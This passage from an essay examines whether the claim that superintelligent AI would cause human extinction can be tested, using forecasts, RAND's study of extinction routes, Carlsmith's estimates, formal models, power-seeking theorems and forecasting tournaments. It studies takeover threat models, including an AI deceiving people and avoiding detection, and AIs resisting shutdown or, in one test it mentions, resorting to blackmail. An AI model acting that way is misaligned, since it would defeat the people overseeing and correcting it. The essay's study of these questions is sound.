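The theory's predictions about the route to advanced AI fared worse. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) collects examples of overconfidence that Garfinkel describes as cherry-picked. The most important comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky said he tended to imagine "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team would combine a few deep insights with published research to write a program clever enough to reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion would follow. When Hanson pressed him, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by a factor of 10^20 in not much more than a week, once the AI had developed the right nanotechnology.

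Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data. AI developers have since needed enormous amounts of both, so Garfinkel judges that later events fit Hanson's view better, although Hanson didn't foresee modern neural networks either.

Yudkowsky's defenders say this is unfair. In a later paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky did count more computing power and faster computers among the things an AI could invest in to become smarter. One defender added that better algorithms account for about half of the recent progress towards general AI. These are fair replies to the charge that he thought hardware didn't matter, but they don't support the part of his scenario about who would build the AI and with what, in which a small team builds it in a basement. Whether AI will rapidly improve itself, the other part of the scenario, is still open, and Williams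 describes a continuing debate about whether today's models can speed up AI research.

Garfinkel also reviewed Yudkowsky's older forecasts. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought people were virtually certain to misuse it, perhaps destroying the planet. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Both forecasts failed. But he was about twenty when he made the first, and on his website he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. This seems a good reason not to use those forecasts against his present theory. They are still weak evidence about how confident he tends to be, and the disclaimer doesn't cover the 2008 debate.

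Predicted dates often fail in this field. Armstrong and colleagues analysed 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, collected by two MIRI researchers. Excluding dates after 2100, the forecasts had a standard deviation of about 26 years, and experts agreed with each other no more than non-experts did. Over a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years from when they were writing, regardless of the year.

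Another failure concerns neural networks, which Yudkowsky dismissed and mocked as a way to build AI, according to a critic in the 2024 discussion. The extinction claim of 2025 is about such networks, so the conclusion has stayed the same although the technology is not the one he originally had in mind. A defender can say that this shows how general the argument is, since it was always about capable minds and never about a programming method. But if the argument is that general, the details of today's networks can't be much evidence for it.

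### What it would want

The theory makes claims about what AIs will be capable of and, more importantly, about what they will want. Some of MIRI's best-known illustrations were stories about wishes that go wrong. In one, Yudkowsky imagined an "Outcome Pump", a device that makes whatever its owner specifies come true. A man uses it to get his mother out of a burning building, and the building explodes and throws her out. The same critic said that, after such stories, it was surprising how easily developers made language models that "basically just do what we want".

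Defenders answer that the stories were about making a machine *care* about the right things, and that MIRI never doubted that a smart AI would understand a request. On that reading, helpful chatbots don't refute the theory. But the theory didn't lead anybody to expect them, so they favour any rival theory that did. How much weight this deserves depends on whether anyone held such a rival theory at the time. Barnett and colleagues fault Yudkowsky and Soares for failing to predict that AIs this capable would be easy to make friendly, but they name nobody who did predict it.

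The theory's best prediction about motives came from outside MIRI. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs of almost any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps with nearly any goal. Armstrong and colleagues found his paper much better as a warning about what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. That judgement has held up well. Some models have resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests, but most AIs in ordinary use don't behave this way.

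Omohundro's claim about motives deserves more credit than the mathematical successes because he made it long before anyone could test it. But its success is still weak support for the extinction claim. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that resist being switched off, so they might resist shutdown in a test simply by imitating those stories.

### How the sceptics did

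Sceptics about AI have made bad predictions too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared AI research to alchemy in 1965, claimed that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language, which chatbots now do routinely. His nearer-term predictions were better: he correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and that decent chess programs were a long way off. Armstrong and colleagues treat him as an intelligent outsider who did remarkably well. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, did much worse, though they were among the best-qualified people in the world. They thought that ten carefully chosen people could make significant progress on problems such as language and abstraction in a single summer.

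The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI was impossible because a machine could never recognise the truth of its own "Gödel sentence", a true statement that a formal system cannot prove about itself. Armstrong and colleagues note that it is unclear how to test this, since the argument does not limit what a machine could do. The most they could infer from it was that self-reference would cause problems for advanced AIs. Barnett's complaint about MIRI would also apply to Lucas.

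More recent forecasters have tended to expect too little of AI in mathematics. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the famous Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026.

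A good forecaster's 10% predictions should come true one time in ten, so a single case doesn't show that the forecast was bad. Christiano's 8% also came true, and if the two events were independent, the chance of both was only 0.8%. But that figure exaggerates the case against the forecasters, because these two forecasts stand out precisely because the outcomes were surprising. Breakthroughs like these are also very hard to predict. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs new insight as well as hard work, and asked how anyone could predict when someone would solve it.

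These forecasters weren't necessarily sceptical about extinction, and Christiano takes the danger seriously. Their errors are evidence that AI can advance faster than well-informed people expect, which supports Yudkowsky's view only on that point.

Kokotajlo has a sharper complaint about the sceptics. By his account, MIRI said that general AI was coming and would kill everyone, and everyone else said that it wasn't coming and wouldn't kill everyone if it did. As evidence accumulated, the others conceded that it was coming, then called the rest of MIRI's theory unfalsifiable. Anyone who changed position this way should admit that MIRI was right about the first part. But another participant compared MIRI to the physicists who correctly predicted the Higgs boson. Many of them also expected supersymmetry, a theory in which every known particle has a heavier partner, to explain the boson's mass.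 Experiments have found no such partners, so predicting the boson correctly didn't make those physicists right about what explains its mass.

### Predicting facts and explaining them afterwards

In his 1970 essay on the methodology of scientific research programmes, the philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge a record like this as a whole. He thought Popper was too quick to reject theories, since scientists often keep a good theory despite observations that seem to refute it. He proposed instead to judge a series of theories, which he called a research programme, over time. Each programme has a "hard core" that its supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts, some of which turn out to be true. It is degenerating if its supporters only adjust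 it to fit facts that other people have already found.

Lakatos's favourite example of progress was Newton's theory of gravity. Edmond Halley used it to calculate that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and astronomers saw it that Christmas. Few people would have expected this without Newton's theory.

In MIRI's case, the hard core is that a superintelligence that people don't know how to align would destroy humanity. The belt of supporting assumptions has changed a good deal. Garfinkel points out that a very sudden takeoff was once a central premise, and that many researchers no longer find it convincing. In the mid-2010s, Yudkowsky also relied on "coherence arguments", which infer from theorems about rational choice that a capable AI will act as if it were maximising some quantity. Critics replied that the theorems imply little about how real AIs will behave, and people now make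 these arguments less often. Hand-written programs also gave way to neural networks. The conclusion stayed the same throughout, and Yudkowsky's confidence in it rose from around 50% in the early 2010s to near certainty by 2022.

Barnett and colleagues say that the theory "only ever explains data after the fact", which is almost exactly what Lakatos meant by degeneration. This criticism is largely fair to the part of the theory that says AI will be lethal. MIRI's supporters have made no successful prediction about what AIs want that was specific, dated and unexpected by other people. Omohundro's warning comes closest, but he gave no date and didn't say which systems would show the tendency he described. The programme looks more progressive on capability, because its supporters expected AI to transform the world when most people didn't.

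The optimists' programme has the same weakness. Barnett's group are also explaining a trend after it happened when they point to how much more controllable OpenAI's models have become. Lakatos thought supporters could reasonably stick with a degenerating programme in the hope of a recovery, as long as they kept an honest public record of its successes and failures, so he would not have told either side to give up.

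### What each side expects next

The two sides now expect different kinds of failure. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs have alien drives that only mostly coincide with helpfulness, so more capable models should fail in ways that look less and less human. Barnett and colleagues expect failures to remain recognisably human. They also think the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in today's systems, such as flattery and "reward hacking", in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing the task. A serious failure of a kind nobody had seen in weaker models would therefore count against their view.

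Barnett's group and Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree about the period when AIs have intermediate power. In 2024 Barnett compared the arrival of advanced AI to handing control over to our children. He expected the main dangers, such as gradual changes in culture, to come long after people had handed most work over to AIs. If his group is right that the intermediate period will be long, we should see people win many struggles for control during it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the decisive failure to come too late for people to learn from it.

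In the discussion of the Olympiad bet, Yudkowsky named three observations that would favour Christiano's view of gradual change over his own: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion on training a single model, and the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers, and he thought people would face the dangers of AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on one model. But he was happy to bet on economic growth.

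A doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the recent rate of roughly 3%, it takes more than twenty years. The bet was hard to arrange because Yudkowsky could be sure of winning only when the end was too close for four more years of growth. Christiano suggested paying him if growth jumped from below 10% one year to 50% the next, which would suggest a sudden takeoff. A slower boom would count against the sudden version of Yudkowsky's theory while people were still alive to measure it, but it wouldn't show that the AIs behind the boom were safe.

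## Can the claim be tested by asking for a concrete pathway or a formal model?

A sceptic can ask for one believable way an AI could kill everyone, instead of arguing about old forecasts. In September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic had warned publicly about the danger, Axios asked "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The experts answered that people might turn very powerful AI into a weapon or might lose control of it, but both answers are too general for a sceptic to check.

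Some researchers have tried to test the claim by working through particular routes to extinction in detail. Others have looked for a mathematical model from which they could derive the answer.

### RAND looks for a route

The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

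Popper would have approved of the form of this hypothesis, since one good scenario would refute it, although the word "conclusively" leaves some room for argument. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a catastrophe that left survivors. They looked at three routes:

- Nuclear war: they found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction, even with all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. Some people would probably survive.
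- Pathogens: they could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.
- Climate: ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but deliberate mass production of much more powerful greenhouse gases might not.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report on the last of these, which the team called "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they added that it was unclear what part an AI would play in it. Vermeer says that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI, though not impossible.

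Three sceptics looked for a route to extinction and found one that seemed physically possible and another that they could not rule out. This partly answers the request for a concrete pathway, but it falls well short of showing that an AI would manage either.

The team also concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. the objective of causing extinction
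2. control over the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough
4. the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it.

This list may be the most useful part of the study, because people can check some of it in advance. Andreessen asked how anyone would know that the world was entering a danger zone. One sign, visible to everyone, would be power stations and chip factories that could run for years without human workers, which would bring the fourth requirement much closer to being met. The first requirement is harder to observe, because an AI with hostile aims would have reason to hide them.

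Defenders of the outcome argument would question the first requirement, that an AI must intend to cause extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else. RAND's team thought extinction could not happen by accident on any of their three routes, partly because people would notice and intervene. That is a good reason as long as people can still intervene.

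### Why defenders don't accept the list

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, published by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about such dangers, argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everybody. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next, because nobody could stop it.

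The Observatory also objected that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would keep to three routes that humans had already thought of. To the Observatory, RAND's researchers seemed to be trying to predict the thinking of something much smarter than themselves.

The argument about control is a strong reply to anyone who takes RAND's study to show that AI isn't dangerous, but it doesn't establish that AI could cause extinction. Whether losing a war would lead to extinction depends on what the winner wants. A commenter said that the Observatory had moved the goalposts, and that a reply to RAND should have begun with a concrete strategy that an AI could use. The Observatory called it "inherently frustrating" that the debate depends on whether people find a scenario plausible.

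Showing that a route to extinction would fail can weaken the extinction claim without refuting it. Suppose a defender believes in eight independent routes, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 83%. If RAND's team had shown that three of them were impossible, the chance would have fallen to 67%.

The drop should be bigger if those three were the best candidates anyone had. By conservation of expected evidence, a careful search that finds no watertight plan should also count slightly against the routes nobody has listed, because it suggests that killing everyone is hard in general. A defender can reply that humans are poor at this kind of search, as the 11th-century builders would have been at explaining an air conditioner. That would make the failed search weaker evidence, but it would still count for something.

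### The Sable story

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a concrete pathway in Part II of their book, through the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written by the makers of a video version, Sable starts with a large set of mathematics problems, and the story later includes a global pandemic in several waves. Sable also reasons in raw numbers, whereas today's best models reason in ordinary language.

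*Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says that the Sable story "isn't a prediction". Each choice in a story may seem plausible, but the probability of the whole path soon becomes very low. A story with ten independent plot points, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of coming true. A critic who finds a flaw in the Sable story has therefore shown very little about the extinction claim.

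In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give other ways such a story might begin. Researchers might discover a much better way for AIs to learn. Progress might stall for a decade before a breakthrough. Or AIs might spread gradually through the economy, without any breakthrough, until one day they could push humanity aside if they worked together. Yudkowsky and Soares set their own version close to the present because that was easier to write, and they describe it as "more plausible, and thus less realistic" than the strange future they expect.

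Yudkowsky and Soares think ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than one, since readers could see how many paths lead to the same outcome. But a hundred stories by the same two people would share the same assumptions about what AIs want and how much they can do. Agreement among the stories would show what follows from those assumptions, but it wouldn't be observational evidence, as watching a hundred ice cubes melt would be. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less accept this when they say that their case rests on the arguments in Part I rather than on the details of the story.

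They also invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The challenge is fair, although the details of a story that ends well would be just as improbable as those of one that ends badly.

### Six steps or eight routes

The eight routes above are a disjunctive argument, in which any one of several routes would produce the result. In a conjunctive argument, every one of several steps has to hold. The two forms give very different impressions:

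six steps, each 80% likely: 0.8^6 ≈ 26%

eight routes, each 20% likely: 1 − 0.8^8 ≈ 83%

The first calculation makes the conclusion improbable even though each step is probable, while the second makes it probable even though each route is improbable. A writer can therefore get a lower number by looking for steps or a higher one by looking for routes.

Both calculations assume independence, meaning that learning whether one step or route works wouldn't change the probability that the others do. That is seldom true. If the six steps either all succeed or all fail, the conjunctive argument gives 80%. If all eight routes depend on whether the AI can outwit the people guarding against it, so that either all of them work or none does, the disjunctive argument gives 20%. Complete dependence almost swaps the two answers, and nobody knows how close the real case is to complete dependence or to independence.

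Joe Carlsmith's best-known estimate is conjunctive. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument into six premises, each about what will happen by 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AIs that make and carry out plans, at an affordable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Building aligned AIs of this kind will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
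4. Some misaligned AIs will seek power over humans in ways that do great damage.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

In *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, Carlsmith gave each of six steps a probability and multiplied them to get about 5%. A year later he raised this to more than 10%. Small changes of opinion about several steps can double the result. If all six steps were equally likely, raising each from about 61% to 68% would be enough.

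Carlsmith asked how likely each step is if the earlier ones have already happened, so he could multiply the probabilities without assuming that the steps were independent. But by the fifth step, a forecaster has to imagine a world where misaligned AIs are already causing great damage. It is easy to answer for today's world instead, which makes the estimate too low. Soares and others call this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

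In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3%, which he then thought should be more like 4%. The near agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates use the same premises. Shah called the difference between the two estimates tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. He also noted that the product of the probabilities is a lower bound, since a catastrophe might happen even if one of the premises is false.

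None of these figures estimates the extinction claim, which is about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence. Carlsmith's first two premises are about whether anyone will build a powerful AI at all. If all six premises were equally probable, leaving those two out would raise 5% to about 14%. But an existential catastrophe can include survivors who have permanently lost control of their future, so the chance that everyone dies could be lower.

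Soares reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and agreed that the chance was at least 5%, but thought the figure much too low. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted under his forum name So8res (2022), he puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) Soares lists what has to go right for people to survive. The world has to be in a state where someone can use AI to make things safe. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, noticing every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it. And the organisation that gets there first has to tell real solutions from fake ones, under great pressure, without leaking its methods.

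Soares acknowledged that if multiplying the probabilities of the steps to disaster understates the risk, multiplying the probabilities of the steps to survival may understate the chance of survival. He agreed that the steps are correlated, because an institution that handles one problem well will probably handle others well. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product, and adding more problems to the list can't push it below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. But he thinks he is unlikely to be wrong, and cites the US government's early ban on private Covid tests as evidence.

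His estimate is easier to test than it first appears, because much of it depends on a prediction about people and institutions. Anyone can watch whether governments and companies handle AI more competently than they handled the pandemic.

titotal, whose chess games against Stockfish came up earlier, found a gap in the list. Soares never states as a premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, although his conclusion needs it. Rob Bensinger, who edited the post, replied that human intelligence is a poor standard to beat. Only a year or so passed between the first time a program beat a professional at the board game Go and the last time a professional beat the best program. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) adds that this step is itself disjunctive. An AI could outperform human scientists through speed, or through mathematical ability, or through any of several other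 advantages, and one might be enough.

That is a reasonable case for one step of the argument, though contests in the world may not resemble games. But many routes to greater ability don't make the whole argument disjunctive, because the AI's aims must still conflict with people's. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives a better reason for Soares's framing. It objects that Carlsmith considers how to avoid a catastrophe, when people need to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. A world that reaches 2070 unharmed could still be in danger afterward.

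### Asking sceptics for a survival story

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, three philosophers, ask the sceptics for a pathway instead. In *AI Survival Stories*, they start from a simple argument that AIs will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive only if one of these premises is false, which could happen in four main ways:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and nobody manages to build such AIs.
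- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: the AIs are extremely powerful, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI with destructive goals.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a danger gets through only if it passes through a hole in every one. They then give a reason to doubt each slice. AI is attracting so much money and talent that a technical plateau looks unlikely. A ban would need agreement from countries that all want the benefits. AIs and people may compete for scarce resources, and people's plans to control AIs give the two sides another reason for conflict. Oversight has to become more reliable as AIs become more powerful.

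For Cappelen and his colleagues, one working layer is enough for survival, whereas in Soares's post a long list of things must all go right. They need not disagree, since a single layer such as alignment may depend on many of the items on Soares's list. But the first account makes survival look more likely to a casual reader than the second does. If each of the four layers had an independent 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction would be only about 6%.

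The Swiss cheese model gives less support to the extinction claim, because both plateaus are ways of never building a superintelligence. Once someone has built one, only alignment and oversight remain, and if each still has an even chance of failing, the risk is 25%. Cappelen and colleagues also ask a broader question than whether everyone dies, since they count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy within a few thousand years as destruction.

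They say that this approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive. Asking optimists which layer they are relying on is useful, because each reason for optimism can then be tested against its own evidence. An optimist who trusts oversight, for example, should worry if AIs start evading their monitors. But sceptics don't have to pick one story. They can adapt a reply from Yudkowsky and Soares and say that things could turn out well in many ways and nobody can say which it will be. It isn't obvious that this reply works any better for people who predict extinction without saying how it will happen.

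### What a formal model would have to contain

A mathematical model might avoid these arguments over framing, because its assumptions are explicit and anyone can check what follows from them. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what such a model would need to contain. They consider Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the hypothesis that almost any goal people could specify would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it without limit. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

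They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. The argument for it that they examine has four parts:

1. People will never specify their values perfectly.
2. An AI with an imperfect goal will have reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on those surroundings.
4. Restrictions on the AI will fail if it is powerful enough, because the world offers several ways round them.

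The whole is conjunctive, with a disjunction inside the fourth part.

To explain their method, Kovarik and colleagues imagine that Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it is aimed at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. They want to settle this with a model, but neither knows enough physics to predict the real flight.

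They only need a model that can test Bob's argument, and they can say in advance what that requires. The model must represent the directions of the rocket and the Moon, let the Moon move, and include the rocket's travel time. A model with a stationary Moon can't test the argument, however exact it is in other ways. A model can also meet these conditions and still be inadequate. For example, if it leaves out the Moon's diameter, it can't distinguish a hit from a near miss.

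Kovarik and colleagues apply the same method to the argument about AI and get five necessary conditions, which they label NC0 to NC4:

- NC0: whoever made the model must have tried to make it reasonably accurate. Chess is a fine model of chess, but a poor one of a war between medieval kingdoms.
- NC1: the things people care about can't be basic parts of the model. One in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" has assumed away the difficulty of specifying values.
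- NC2: the AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything in its surroundings.
- NC3: some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- NC4: the model must contain at least one of the general features that could let an AI get round restrictions, such as other agents who respond to what it does, or effects its designers didn't know about.

They add a sixth condition, roughly "formally solvable" (FS), for anyone who wants a proof. A team of outstanding experts must be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. Some versions of poker meet this condition, but the real world meets only the other five.

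Each of the conditions NC1 to NC4 makes a model more complicated, and a model that meets them all may be too complicated to solve. Experiments are the alternative, but informative ones might require building the dangerous AI. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that extinction from AI, whether or not it is a real danger, is "invisible to existing scientific methods".

They offer this as a possibility and haven't proved that no solvable model could meet all the conditions. If they are right, sceptics face the same difficulty, because a mathematical proof that powerful AI would spare humanity also needs a model in which it could fail to. Researchers can still either run experiments in a model that is too complex to solve or divide the problem into smaller questions and model those separately.

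Even a proof of the law would not show that AI will cause extinction. Kovarik and colleagues study what they call its weak version, which concerns unlimited optimisation, and say that someone can accept it while doubting that AI poses much risk. Perhaps no real machine could optimise hard enough. To support the extinction claim, someone would also have to show how much optimisation it takes to kill everyone and that a superintelligence would reach that amount.

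### A model of runaway self-improvement

One smaller question is whether an AI could make itself vastly more intelligent in a short time. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, takes this up using a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of increase in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how strongly the AI resists improvement. If a smarter AI puts proportionally more effort into improving itself, and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that recalcitrance may rise too, because an AI would make the easy improvements first. With I for intelligence and positive constants a, b, c and d, the formula becomes:

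rate of increase = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

As I gets large, this approaches the constant a/c. Intelligence then grows by about the same amount each year and never explodes.

To test whether recalcitrance would rise, Benthall looks at prediction, which almost any plan requires. He treats the AI as using Bayes' rule and considers four ways it might predict better. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its prior probabilities by reasoning alone, because by definition they are what it believed before seeing any data. It could gather more informative data, but only by interacting with the outside world. An AI with access only to its own code would therefore soon run out of improvements.

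This is a reasonable objection to the old picture of a program in a basement that rewrites itself overnight. Benthall says it isn't decisive, and there are several ways around it. An AI with money and an internet connection can acquire hardware and data. Showing that limits exist also doesn't show how high they are, so the ones he identifies may be far above human level. Steady growth might also be enough. If intelligence could be measured on a simple scale, an AI that added its starting level of intelligence each year would be eleven times as intelligent after ten years, compared with 1,024 times for one that doubled every year.

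Benthall doesn't dispute the rest of the argument, and provisionally accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would determine the world's fate. If he is right about self-improvement, people would have more time to notice problems. That would count against the sudden version of the theory, but the extinction claim could still be true if extinction came slowly.

### Theorems about power

Another group of models deals with what an AI would want. Instrumental convergence is Omohundro's idea that almost any goal would lead an AI to protect itself and acquire resources. Alex Turner, who later insisted that MIRI's theory must be falsifiable, proved theorems with colleagues in 2021 that seem to support instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains the theorems and argues that they don't establish what the case for catastrophe needs.

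Turner and colleagues study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much it values later rewards. They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, on average, across the goals it might have:

power of s = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (best value achievable from s − reward in s)

Subtracting the reward in s leaves only future rewards, and the fraction keeps the result finite when the agent is very patient. The theorems show, roughly, that a state with more options has at least as much power as one with fewer, for most ways of distributing rewards among the states. Under further conditions, moving towards more options is also the best choice for most distributions.

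Suppose, as a simplified case, that an agent can end up permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, and that its reward depends only on which one. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. With 99 alternatives to being switched off, it would do better by staying on in 99% of the possible assignments.

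Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which isn't evidence that an AI would try to take over. An AI that was already trying would need to avoid shutdown, since otherwise people could stop it. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents like theirs would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but didn't argue for this at length. Power in their sense also isn't necessarily sinister, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who suggests that disempowering humans might reduce an AI's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

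His second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. In the simplified case, with 97 Dreamland states and three others, Dreamland would be the best choice in 97% of assignments. So if the theorems predict what AIs will do, we could make most AIs harmless by offering them Dreamland. If this seems implausible, it is presumably because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same. But then the number of states isn't a good guide to what an agent will choose, and the same doubt applies to the original result about shutdown.

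Thorstad's third objection is that we learn little about the agent we have by rearranging its rewards. An AI that values being switched off will accept being switched off, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it resist. The rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them instead, and the counting argument about goals had the same difficulty.

The rocket example helps explain why the theorems leave so many questions unanswered. Turner's model is simple enough to prove things about, and Kovarik and colleagues list simple decision problems like it among those that meet their condition for proofs. But in the model, "switched off" is a basic state and there are no people who could die. The model therefore fails NC1 and NC3, and can't be used to test whether power-seeking leads to extinction.

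Thorstad distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help an AI achieve many goals, that AIs will probably pursue some power, and that they will probably pursue so much that humanity permanently loses control. Money, for example, would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, and he works for a salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Only the third claim supports a prediction of catastrophe, and he thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the first.

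Thorstad is less convincing about why AIs would have similar scruples. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for good moral reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that any well-trained chatbot would say this, whatever its drives were. The known cases of AIs learning the wrong goal, such as one that collected keys when it should have been opening chests, are better evidence for Thorstad. These mistakes were nowhere near catastrophic. Many of the systems were also very simple, so a model trained on most of human knowledge may be much less prone to such mistakes. Researchers can test that by checking whether they become rarer as models become more capable.

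## Can forecasts, bets and markets test the claim?

Forecasters learn how good they are by comparing their probabilities with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, which counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, then squares the difference between that number and the forecaster's probability, so lower scores are better. If people survive to 2100, someone who gave extinction by then a 50% chance will score 0.25, and someone who gave it no chance will score a perfect 0. If everyone dies, nobody will be able to calculate the scores, even though the second forecaster's would be 1, the worst possible.

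The surest way to get a good score on this question is therefore to answer 0%, however great the danger. Bets have the same problem, since anyone who bets on extinction and wins can't collect. People have tried to get around this by scoring forecasters on other questions, asking what early evidence would change their minds, paying the pessimist in advance, and looking at how investors use their money.

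### Scoring people on other questions

If the people who forecast best over a few years were also the most worried about AI, or the least, that would be indirect evidence about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the forecasts needed to check this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022, and its 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. On questions that nobody could settle in time, the organisers also asked them to predict what other participants would say. This gives people a reason to take an unscorable question seriously, but it rewards them for predicting the group's opinion, which may be wrong.

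The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Months of structured debate barely narrowed the gap.

Like Carlsmith's estimate, both figures allow for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence in time. A forecaster who was certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone, but saw only a 3% chance of anyone building one by 2100, would also answer 3%.

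By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. But both groups had expected too little of AI, as the institute explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These are the probabilities they gave to results that AI went on to achieve:

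| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but that is much too strong because the results aren't independent. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got all four wrong, so it is fairer to count them as one surprise, or perhaps two.

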